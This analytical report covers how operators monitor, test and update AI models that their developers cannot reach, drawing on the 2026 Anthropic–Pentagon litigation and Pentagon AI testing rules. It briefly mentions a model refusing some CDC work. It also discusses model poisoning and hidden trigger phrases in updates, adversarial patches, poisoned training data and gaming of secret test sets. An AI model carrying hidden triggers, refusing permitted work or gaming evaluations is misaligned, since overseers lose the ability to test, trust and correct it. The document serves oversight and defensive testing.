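The two approaches suit different parts of the software. A change that helps the drone keep its course under jamming can go to a few crews within days if they record the version and can restore the old one. A change to how the drone recognises targets, or follows them after the link fails, should first pass a central test, even if that takes an extra day or two. Avengers Labs already has the labelled footage and the validation set for much of this work. The ministry could also require the test for models trained elsewhere, and add scenes from the latest fighting every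 week so that developers don't prepare for outdated disguises.

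## Language models that their developers cannot reach

A company that hosts its own chatbot can read the logs and replace a filter for every user at once. When the same model runs on an isolated government network, the developer receives no telemetry and cannot install a correction, so the people who run the network have to monitor the model. An attendee at one of NIST's workshops asked how to monitor an AI system in an air-gapped environment. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers don't know how others use their models unless the organisations that deploy them monitor that use and share what they learn. Developers also cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded to their own machines.

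Most of the public evidence about isolated networks comes from a 2026 legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It concerned classified military networks, which can link many sites and so are not always strictly air-gapped, but the developer still cannot reach a model running on them.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans in its terms. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. In late February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate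 Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies from hostile countries.

In a four-page memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, made the technical argument that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says* (2026) reports that government lawyers repeated this warning to a California court in March. Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

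A company can suspend a model that it hosts, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for all users in June 2026. But in April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks, Newsday reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company said that it had no view of the deployed model, no technical means to control it and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test each model before using it.

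The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, who wrote it, drew on statements from two Anthropic executives:

- Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and plays no part in running it.
- The installed model is static. It does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
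- Anthropic cannot see what users type.
- Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and this safeguard cannot block an answer.
- The two red lines exist only in the contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account. However, the Pentagon was auditing the software for intrusions, and its lawyers did not dispute the account or claim that the audit had found wrongdoing.

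In his memo, Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. A static model cannot change in this way, but it can still become less accurate as the world changes. A model installed in March has no information about a weapon that first appears in June, unless a user gives it a document about the weapon. Only the operator has the prompts and answers needed to measure this kind of decline.

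### From a remote switch to a poisoned update

The government soon changed its argument. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now warned of "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would build a hidden fault or restriction into a new version and the Pentagon would install it without noticing.

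This is technically more plausible, because Anthropic trains every version of Claude. As with target recognition on drones, tests can easily miss a rare fault. If a new version wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 varied requests for a 95% chance of seeing it do so. A saboteur could also make the fault appear only after a particular phrase, which might never come up in testing.

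A model can obstruct government work without any sabotage. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome or thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. Testing the model on the agency's ordinary work would probably have revealed the refusals before deployment.

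Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a poisoned model, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A hidden trigger would be just as hard to find in a rival's model, so the government's case against Anthropic in particular rested on its distrust of the company.

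The judges in Washington gave more weight to future versions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas suggested at the May hearing that it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or its successor, because everyone knew the military would need a very different one within three months. He said that even without a kill switch, "The model is unpredictable." Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as calling the model "a fundamental black box".

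### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws against the company, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and so two courts heard the dispute.

In California, Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning this. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

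In Washington, the appeals court upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority read a 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the person's motive. Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate and deceptive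 subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product.

The two courts disagreed less about the technology than these results suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and its answer about new versions would hold even if Anthropic were right about everything it said about the installed model. By this reasoning, a supplier can be a risk because the customer will need its next model. The same reasoning could apply to any developer that limits how customers use its models, including those that replaced Anthropic.

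On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation upheld in Washington remains in force.

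### How an update gets onto an isolated network

Lin's order describes most of the process by which a new Claude model reaches the Pentagon's systems. With the steps that any isolated network needs, it runs as follows:

1. **Delivery.** Anthropic trains a complete new model, because engineers cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, and gives it to the Pentagon or a contractor. If the network is strictly air-gapped, someone carries the file in on a disk or sends it over a one-way link, then checks its hash against the developer's.
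2. **Testing.** The cloud provider and the Pentagon check the model's security and run their own evaluations. Testers use prompts that imitate real work, and compare the answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not run or supervise the tests.
3. **Approval.** Officials decide whether the model may go into operational use.
4. **Installation.** The operator replaces the old model with the new one.
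5. **Retention.** The operator keeps the old model, together with the settings and instructions that worked with it, in case the new one has problems.

The order does not mention whether the Pentagon keeps old versions. If the Pentagon does, it can roll back without Anthropic's help, since the old file still works and nobody outside can disable it. It can also run both versions on the same prompts and compare the outputs. Keeping old versions is a good defence against a faulty update, whether the fault is deliberate or accidental, but only if somebody notices it.

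When the Pentagon updates a language model, installation is the quickest step. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on secure military networks, says models are simple to swap. But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, calls software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and says installing Microsoft Office takes months. Most of the update time therefore goes to testing and approval, and the Pentagon has set a target for fielding new models faster.

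This process is most burdensome for small corrections. On a hosted chatbot, the developer can often fix a problem by retraining a separate filter, which may take only days. Claude Gov's safeguard cannot block anything, so a correction from Anthropic has to come as a new model. The operator then has to check that the new model still does everything the old one did well, even if Anthropic meant to change only one behaviour. An operator with enough skilled staff could add its own filter in the meantime.

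### Who notices a fault?

The operator of an isolated network holds the logs, but it sees far fewer cases than a company that serves the public. Suppose a model makes a certain dangerous mistake on one request in 100,000. A public chatbot with 10 million requests a day would produce ten examples in less than two and a half hours, while an isolated network with 20,000 requests a day would take 50 days. The network's users may also not recognise the mistakes or connect them with one another.

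The developer may find a fault and fix it in the public version while the isolated copy keeps making the same mistake. The developer cannot check whether the mistake is causing harm there, and the operator will not know to look for it unless someone passes on a warning. Even if the warning comes quickly, the old model stays in use until the new one has passed its tests.

Other faults occur only inside the network. A model might misread an abbreviation that means something different in classified documents than in public ones. The developer will never see this error in its own logs, and its next model will probably repeat it unless the operator reports it.

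Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. That is weak evidence of quality when the developer cannot see the prompts, because users may have found many mistakes and reported them to a contractor or to nobody. The risk scores could help the Pentagon find misuse by its own staff, but only if someone there reads them, and it is unclear from the order whether anyone does.

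### Replacing Claude in 2026

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10, a few days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and he expected to finish the rest by the end of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven, a Palantir system for military intelligence and targeting, had switched months earlier.

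If a swap takes minutes, most of those six months were spent on other work. Claude sat on top of existing software in many places, and engineers had to disconnect it from each one, then connect a replacement that had passed its own security reviews. The instructions users had written for Claude might also produce worse results with another model, so each workflow needed testing again.

Users had to adjust as well. As Scientific American points out, people learn a model's habits by trial and error, including which answers need a second look. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. As a result, even a more accurate model can let more errors through at first. Suppose each model writes 1,000 summaries:

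| | Errors made | Errors that analysts catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, whose habits analysts know | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| New model, in its first weeks | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, but twice as many reach the people who rely on the summaries. That number should fall as analysts gain experience with the new model. To speed this up, the operator could run both models on the same documents before the switch and show analysts where the new one goes wrong.

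Michael's 90% figure measures progress in moving work, and he gave no comparable figure for quality. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. They may have been comparing new models with a months-old version of Claude. A fair test would give all the models the same tasks and count their errors, preferably without telling the graders which model wrote each answer.

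The software around a model can matter more than the model, because a better model would not remove the software's limits. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email.

Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, whoever made it. With several approved models, an operator can switch quickly if one supplier withdraws or falls behind. The operator can also, without help from either developer, give two models the same question and examine the cases where they disagree. But each extra model needs its own tests and approvals, and users have to learn its faults.

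### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. One NIST workshop attendee described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The table compares this arrangement with the other two.

| | Hosted chatbot | Isolated government network | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the logs? | The developer, within its privacy terms | The operator | The user, if there are any logs |
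| Who installs a new version? | The developer | The operator, after testing | The user, if willing |
| Who can remove a filter? | The developer | The operator | The user |
| Who can end all use? | The developer | The operator, on its own network | Nobody |

The developer cannot correct mistakes in copies that people already have, so it has to do most of its checks before release. It can remove dangerous material from the training data and test whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. Those tests should include versions that the testers have retrained to stop refusing, because users can do the same. The developer can also stage the release by first offering the model as a hosted service, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights only if the results are acceptable.

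Once a model has been released for download, its safety depends on the user. A hospital can run a filter alongside the model, keep logs, compare its answers with those of doctors, and install corrected versions. A criminal can skip all of this, and will keep the old version if they benefit from a weakness in it.

The developer can forbid certain uses in a licence but cannot see whether users comply. Another workshop attendee warned that people can retrain models to produce child sexual abuse material and that many organisations do not monitor for such violations. Tracing output to the model is also unreliable. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that hostile users can easily remove watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text as machine-written.

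Investigators can still observe the effects on victims. For example, a company may find traces of an attack on its network, but those traces may not show which model the attacker used, if any.

The response to an attack depends on whether the model is hosted or downloaded. If someone resells access to a hosted model, its developer can look for the account and close it. If the attacker runs a downloaded model, the developer has no account to close, so the targets have to defend themselves, for example by fixing known weaknesses sooner. Monitoring through victims also starts only after an attack has begun, and it misses attacks that nobody detects.

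### Independence from the supplier, and its price

Downloading a model would remove the Pentagon's worry that the supplier could take it away, but not its worry about getting newer versions. If the developer stopped publishing them, the Pentagon would have to retrain the model itself or keep one that was "trapped in amber". Retraining requires suitable data and skilled staff, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that many federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms. A downloaded file could also contain a hidden trigger, just as a supplier's update could.

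Although a model with open weights is harder to monitor once it has spread, it is easier to study before use. Rao and colleagues cite a growing consensus that a rigorous evaluation needs access to a model's internal workings, which a hosted service normally hides. An operator with the weights can examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers, and can let outside experts do the same.

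An isolated model is probably worth the extra work for an army that might lose its connection in a war, or whose prompts would reveal its plans. A small company with no specialists would usually be safer with a hosted model, because it would gain little from independence and would have nobody to do the monitoring that the supplier would otherwise do. Anyone running an isolated model has to budget for that monitoring from the start, including people to label a random sample of answers and regular tests that the alarms still work.

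The operator can recover part of what it loses without giving the developer access to its network. When the developer fixes a fault elsewhere, it can send the operator a notice with, say, 100 prompts that tend to trigger that fault. The operator runs them inside its network, so no secrets leave. If the installed model fails on 30 of them, the operator can warn users the same day, long before a new model is approved. The operator can also rewrite examples of faults it finds in its own model to leave out secret details, then send them to the developer. For a downloadable model, the developer would have to publish the notice, and attackers would also learn from it which version to keep.

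## How the US military tests AI before and after fielding

An organisation that runs an isolated model has to test each new version itself. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has written rules for such tests. The rules call for evidence that the Navy and Ukraine have not made public, such as scores on cases the developer has never seen. But since 2025 the department has cut the office that oversees operational tests and told its staff to deploy new models faster.

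### Three kinds of test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes developmental from operational testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers look for faults in the design before production begins. For example, they would test a program that finds enemy vehicles in drone video by scoring it on images held back from training and checking that it runs on the drone's computer.

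In operational testing, government testers check whether a military unit can do its job with the system in realistic conditions. Ordinary soldiers operate it, and a red team plays the enemy. The red team might hide vehicles under nets, set out decoys or jam the drone's link. A program that finds 95% of vehicles in the developer's test can still fail here if it raises so many false alarms that the soldiers stop looking at them.

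Testing after fielding repeats parts of both, because the model, its surroundings and the enemy all change.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of AI. Testers must evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its users, and check whether those users notice when the model behaves unexpectedly. They must also consider whether compressing or converting the model for different hardware has changed its behaviour, a risk the Navy runs when it compiles its mine-detection models. Live-fire tests, which examine how well a weapon survives attack, must include poisoned data, disguised inputs and attempts to extract information from the model.

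These duties continue once the system is in use. Testers have to record unexpected outcomes, support automatic alerts and rollback, and make it possible to detect data drift promptly.

The main document on developers' tests of AI is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). GAO notes that test guidance, unlike policy, is generally optional.

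As issued in December 2024, the operational manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It leaves a large gap by excluding generative AI until test procedures for it mature. For example, it covers a model that detects mines but not a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports.

### When a changed model needs a new test

The manual requires each programme's manager to write down in advance what will trigger a retest, rather than setting a universal threshold. The manager must also keep a monitoring plan that identifies changes in the design or the environment. The manual lists new sensors, data and data feeds, as well as changing threats, as reasons to measure performance again. It also warns that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a retrained model needs at least some testing even if the engineers changed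 nothing else.

A reasonable set of triggers would be:

- engineers change the weights, the sensor, the processor or the way they compress the model
- the unit moves to new terrain, or the enemy adopts a new disguise
- the measured error rate passes a limit, or a drift alarm persists
- users give the system a new task, or stop checking its answers

A drone detector that has worked in a desert needs a retest before it is used in a forest, even if its software hasn't changed.

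### Why some test data must stay secret

The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and use the second, the validation set, to adjust its settings. They share the third with the testers so both measure the model the same way. Only the testers may see the fourth, the independent test set. It must have no cases in common with the other three and must include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

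Testers keep test cases secret partly because a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident. Even an honest developer who sees only the scores gains an unfair advantage by submitting many versions. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the testers score each on 400 cases. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or two percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average, purely by luck, but would score about 80% on new cases.

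Testers can slow this down by reporting only a pass or a fail. But developers need to see failures to fix them, and once they have seen a case, it no longer belongs in the secret set. Testers therefore have to keep replacing cases, and they also need new ones because the enemy changes.

Under the manual, testers may also expand the independent set over time. If they only add cases, the more numerous old ones can hide poor results on the new ones. Suppose the set has 10,000 old images and 500 of vehicles under a new kind of netting. A detector that correctly handles 95% of the old images and 50% of the new ones scores 93% overall, which looks like a minor decline. Testers should report the recent cases separately and run the old and new versions of the model on both groups.

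### How adversarial benchmarks are built

An adversarial benchmark measures how a model copes with inputs that someone has altered to deceive it. Researchers usually build one as follows:

1. They choose a task and score the model on ordinary labelled cases.
2. They set limits on what the attacker may change, such as a small amount of each pixel or one printed patch in the scene.
3. They decide what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the answers.
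4. They run several attacks on every case, and count the case as correct only if the model withstands them all.

The result is the robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min over allowed δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here xᵢ is one of n inputs, yᵢ its correct answer, f the model and δ an alteration within the limits. The bracket is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Taking the minimum means that an input counts as wrong if even one allowed alteration makes the model get it wrong. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 images right. One attack fools it on 30 of those 90 and another on 25, with 15 in common. Together they fool it on 40, so its robust accuracy is 50%. Researchers can never try every alteration, so a better attack might lower the figure further.

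The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, supported much of this work through Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme announced in 2019. GARD researchers released a shared testbed called Armory so that different teams could run the same attacks on the same defences. They also published about 1,000 photographs, taken in public places, of printed patches designed to make a program detect objects that were not there. The photographs varied in distance, angle and light, but the set was fixed, so a developer could prepare for it.

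### Do laboratory attacks work on a battlefield?

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a DARPA call for research proposals, argues that most published attacks on AI are a poor guide to the danger in war. It points out that laboratory researchers usually control the input completely and have full access to the model's weights. A real attacker has to obtain the weights and place the alteration where the sensor will detect it, and weather, glare or movement can then spoil the effect.

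An attack must overcome all of these obstacles, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a printed patch fools a detector 80% of the time in the laboratory. If an enemy can place it in a drone's path half the time, and the angle and light are right on 40% of those occasions, the patch works on 16% of flights (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4). DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper limit on what such attacks can do, and considers it an open question how close real attacks come to that limit.

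Laboratory tests can also miss dangers because they cover only the finished model, not the system that produces it. DARPA gives the example of an attacker who breaks into the store of training data and poisons it so that a vehicle drives badly in one kind of environment but normally on the test range. This fault would be in every copy of the model, whereas an adversarial patch has to work again on each flight.

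SABER is meant to measure these risks with two nine-month exercises. In the first, an opposing team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, the team tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The team may use printed objects, hacking and electronic interference, but it has to attack the AI, so hacking the steering directly doesn't count.

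Each exercise has experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The first uses only existing tools and sets a baseline for the rest. DARPA scores attack methods by performance, cost and time, since a method that takes a month to prepare may be useless in battle. The programme is due to last 24 months, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). BAE Systems received a $3.9 million award for attack tools and methods, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Like the testing manual, SABER leaves out generative AI.

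The opposing team receives no passwords or weights in advance, while under the manual, official testers get access to the training data and the model's technical details. Testers with this access find weaknesses quickly and show how bad an attack could be. A team that starts without it shows what an enemy could achieve in the time available. But nine months may be too short to represent a rival state, and an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy its model, so a result obtained without the weights is valid only while the weights stay secret.

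### The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. It sets a target of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers (Department of War, 2026). Officials must report monthly on how quickly their projects deploy AI. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said these speed measures would become benchmarks for programmes across the department.

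The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they delay experiments and fielding. A monthly board can waive any requirement not set by law. It could presumably waive parts of the testing manual, but not the operational test office's approval of test plans for major weapons, which is set by statute. The strategy also calls for measuring how AI affects missions, which a speed measure such as the Navy's mean time to effect does not capture.

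Hegseth's central claim is that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and the Navy's strategy later repeated it. A good argument for this is that units keep fighting with the old model during testing, and that model also makes mistakes and the enemy has had longer to study it. Delay is a real problem at the Pentagon, where GAO found that major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. If better models appear every month, a long test can also use up much of the time in which a model is worth having.

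Suppose the current model completes 60 of every 100 tasks. A new one has a 90% chance of completing 80 and a 10% chance of having a hidden fault that cuts this to 40. If the unit deploys the new model immediately, it completes an average of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76. Now suppose the unit first runs a two-week test that would always reveal the fault. It completes 60 during the test and an average of 78 afterwards, because it keeps the old model if the new one is faulty. If another model replaces this one four weeks after the test begins, the average over those four weeks is 69, so the delay loses more tasks than avoiding the fault saves.

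### The testers' reply

The result depends on how long the model stays in use and what happens when it fails. A faulty model may do worse than miss tasks, for example by marking friendly vehicles as targets. Suppose commanders count that as −40 instead of 40.

| Score of a faulty model | Time in use | Average if deployed at once | Average with a two-week test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 weeks | 76 | 69 |
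| 40 | 26 weeks | 76 | 77 |
| −40 | 4 weeks | 68 | 69 |
| −40 | 26 weeks | 68 | 77 |

Immediate deployment is clearly better only in the first case, where faults are mild and the model is soon out of date. That may describe a tool for drafting routine letters, but not a target detector. The calculation also depends on the 10% chance of a fault and the score of 80, which the department can estimate only by testing.

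Fielding a model quickly lets soldiers find some of its faults in use, but they will miss others. The Navy cannot count mines that nobody detected, and a Ukrainian drone that has lost its link cannot send back data on why it missed. A publicly released chatbot has millions of users, but few of them use it for military work. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, adds that a model's technical measures may not correspond directly to its performance in operations, so a high score on a public benchmark is not enough. It also wants safety rules for tests to account for the different risk to life when no crew is aboard, which could let testers work faster without testing less.

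Testing is also unlikely to cause most of the delay. Programmes often blame problems found in tests, but according to GAO, many programmes begin with unrealistic plans, and the tests reveal faults that were already there.

Hegseth said in a November 2025 speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Testers would reply that the two risks are hard to separate, because a fault missed before purchase becomes an operational risk once soldiers use the system.

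### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses whether the Pentagon's weapons work and which issued the AI testing manual. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery.

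The office has since regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports a total of 45 in January 2026, unevenly spread across areas. The cyber programme was back to 9 of its original 10 posts, while the land warfare area had 5 of its original 19. According to Military Times, the office also lost its emerging technologies directorate, and staff reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that greatly affects drones in Ukraine.

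The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled. Even with the shorter list, there are nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from about two before the cuts.

Coverage is lowest for the fastest programmes. The "middle tier" route lets the armed services skip some of the usual steps to field a weapon sooner. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programmes, and staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid testing required by law.

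These figures measure oversight of testing for all weapons, not just those with AI. The Army, Navy and Air Force still carry out the tests through their own test organisations. GAO identified no weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught, but this is weak reassurance because an overstretched office is less likely to find or report such a fault.

The department's Responsible AI Division is also understaffed. Its task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026), but in February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). In April, 29 of the 64 projects in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished.

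GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. These ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, but the three teams that did not know have probably not decided what should trigger a retest.

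### Rules and contracts that assume one test

GAO's 2025 review found that Pentagon policy requires programmes on the software route to plan for repeated testing as the design changes, but doesn't require this of major weapons or middle-tier programmes, which account for most of the spending. The exception is cybersecurity, which every programme must test repeatedly. The test plan for a new aircraft may therefore be designed for hardware that changes every few years, even if the AI model inside it changes every month.

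Programmes often consult testers too late to fix this. Officials in nearly half the programmes GAO examined had not asked testers for advice when drawing up the purchasing plan. Air Force testers told GAO that getting models and data from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

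GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that officials at all five agencies it studied, including the Pentagon, had similar difficulty deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. NIST officials said that no well-defined, universal tests exist because AI services vary so much. Government guidance, much like the Pentagon's manual, tells agencies to test with data that the supplier cannot see and that closely resemble the data in real use.

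An agency can enforce such tests only if its contract provides for them. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to save time and then could not require the supplier to test the disaster-planning tool after the purchase. Officials on the military's Maven system, also to save time, began without clear requirements and found that they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries. They have since started adding performance requirements to contracts. They also gave several companies small contracts first to test each product before making a larger purchase.

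### Twenty models, updated every month

The 30-day target would create a great deal of work for testers if they gave every new version a full test. Suppose a command uses 20 models, each updated monthly, and a team needs two weeks to test one version:

20 models × 12 updates × 2 weeks = 480 team-weeks a year

Dividing that by 52 gives 9.2, so the command would need just over nine teams working every week of the year. If each team works 44 weeks a year, to allow for holidays and training, the command needs 11 teams. If a tenth of the department's 378 known uses of AI needed monthly tests, the work would occupy about 18 teams all year.

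According to the manual, testers should automate as much as possible. Several quicker tests could replace part of the work, but each misses some problems.

| Quicker test | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay stored cases through the new version | Tasks that the old version did better | New enemy tactics and problems with users |
| Run both versions on recent inputs and study disagreements | Changes in behaviour, without labels for every case | Mistakes that both versions make |
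| Retest only the part that changed | Faults inside that part | Effects on the rest of the system |
| Simulate thousands of missions | Failures in rare weather or dangerous situations | Anything the simulator gets wrong |

The General Services Administration, which buys software for much of the government, runs leading chatbots through the same set of tests over time, partly to see whether a new version is worth its higher price. A military command could run a similar set on its model overnight and have people examine only the failures.

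Retesting only the part that changed is the riskiest shortcut. Suppose engineers change a detector so that it finds more vehicles but raises twice as many false alarms. The detector might score better when tested alone, but only a test with soldiers would show whether the extra alarms overwhelm the person who has to check them.

A command could combine the methods by giving each model a full test every quarter and a two-day automated test for the other eight updates. The full tests would take 160 team-weeks and the short ones 64, so the command would need between four and five teams instead of nine. But a fault the short test cannot detect might remain in a deployed model for up to about two months.

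Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If each update lowers accuracy by one point and the automated test raises an alarm at a three-point drop, the alarm will never go off when each version is compared only with the previous one, but it will go off at the third update when each is compared with a fixed version from the start of the year.

Another option is to test according to the harm a mistake could do. If 5 of the 20 models help choose targets, the command could spend the full two weeks testing each update to those models and two days on each update to the others. That takes 192 team-weeks a year, or fewer than four teams. But a model's risk also depends on how people use it. If staff start using a letter-drafting tool to summarise intelligence about possible targets, it needs the full test before its next update, so someone has to monitor what people use each model for.
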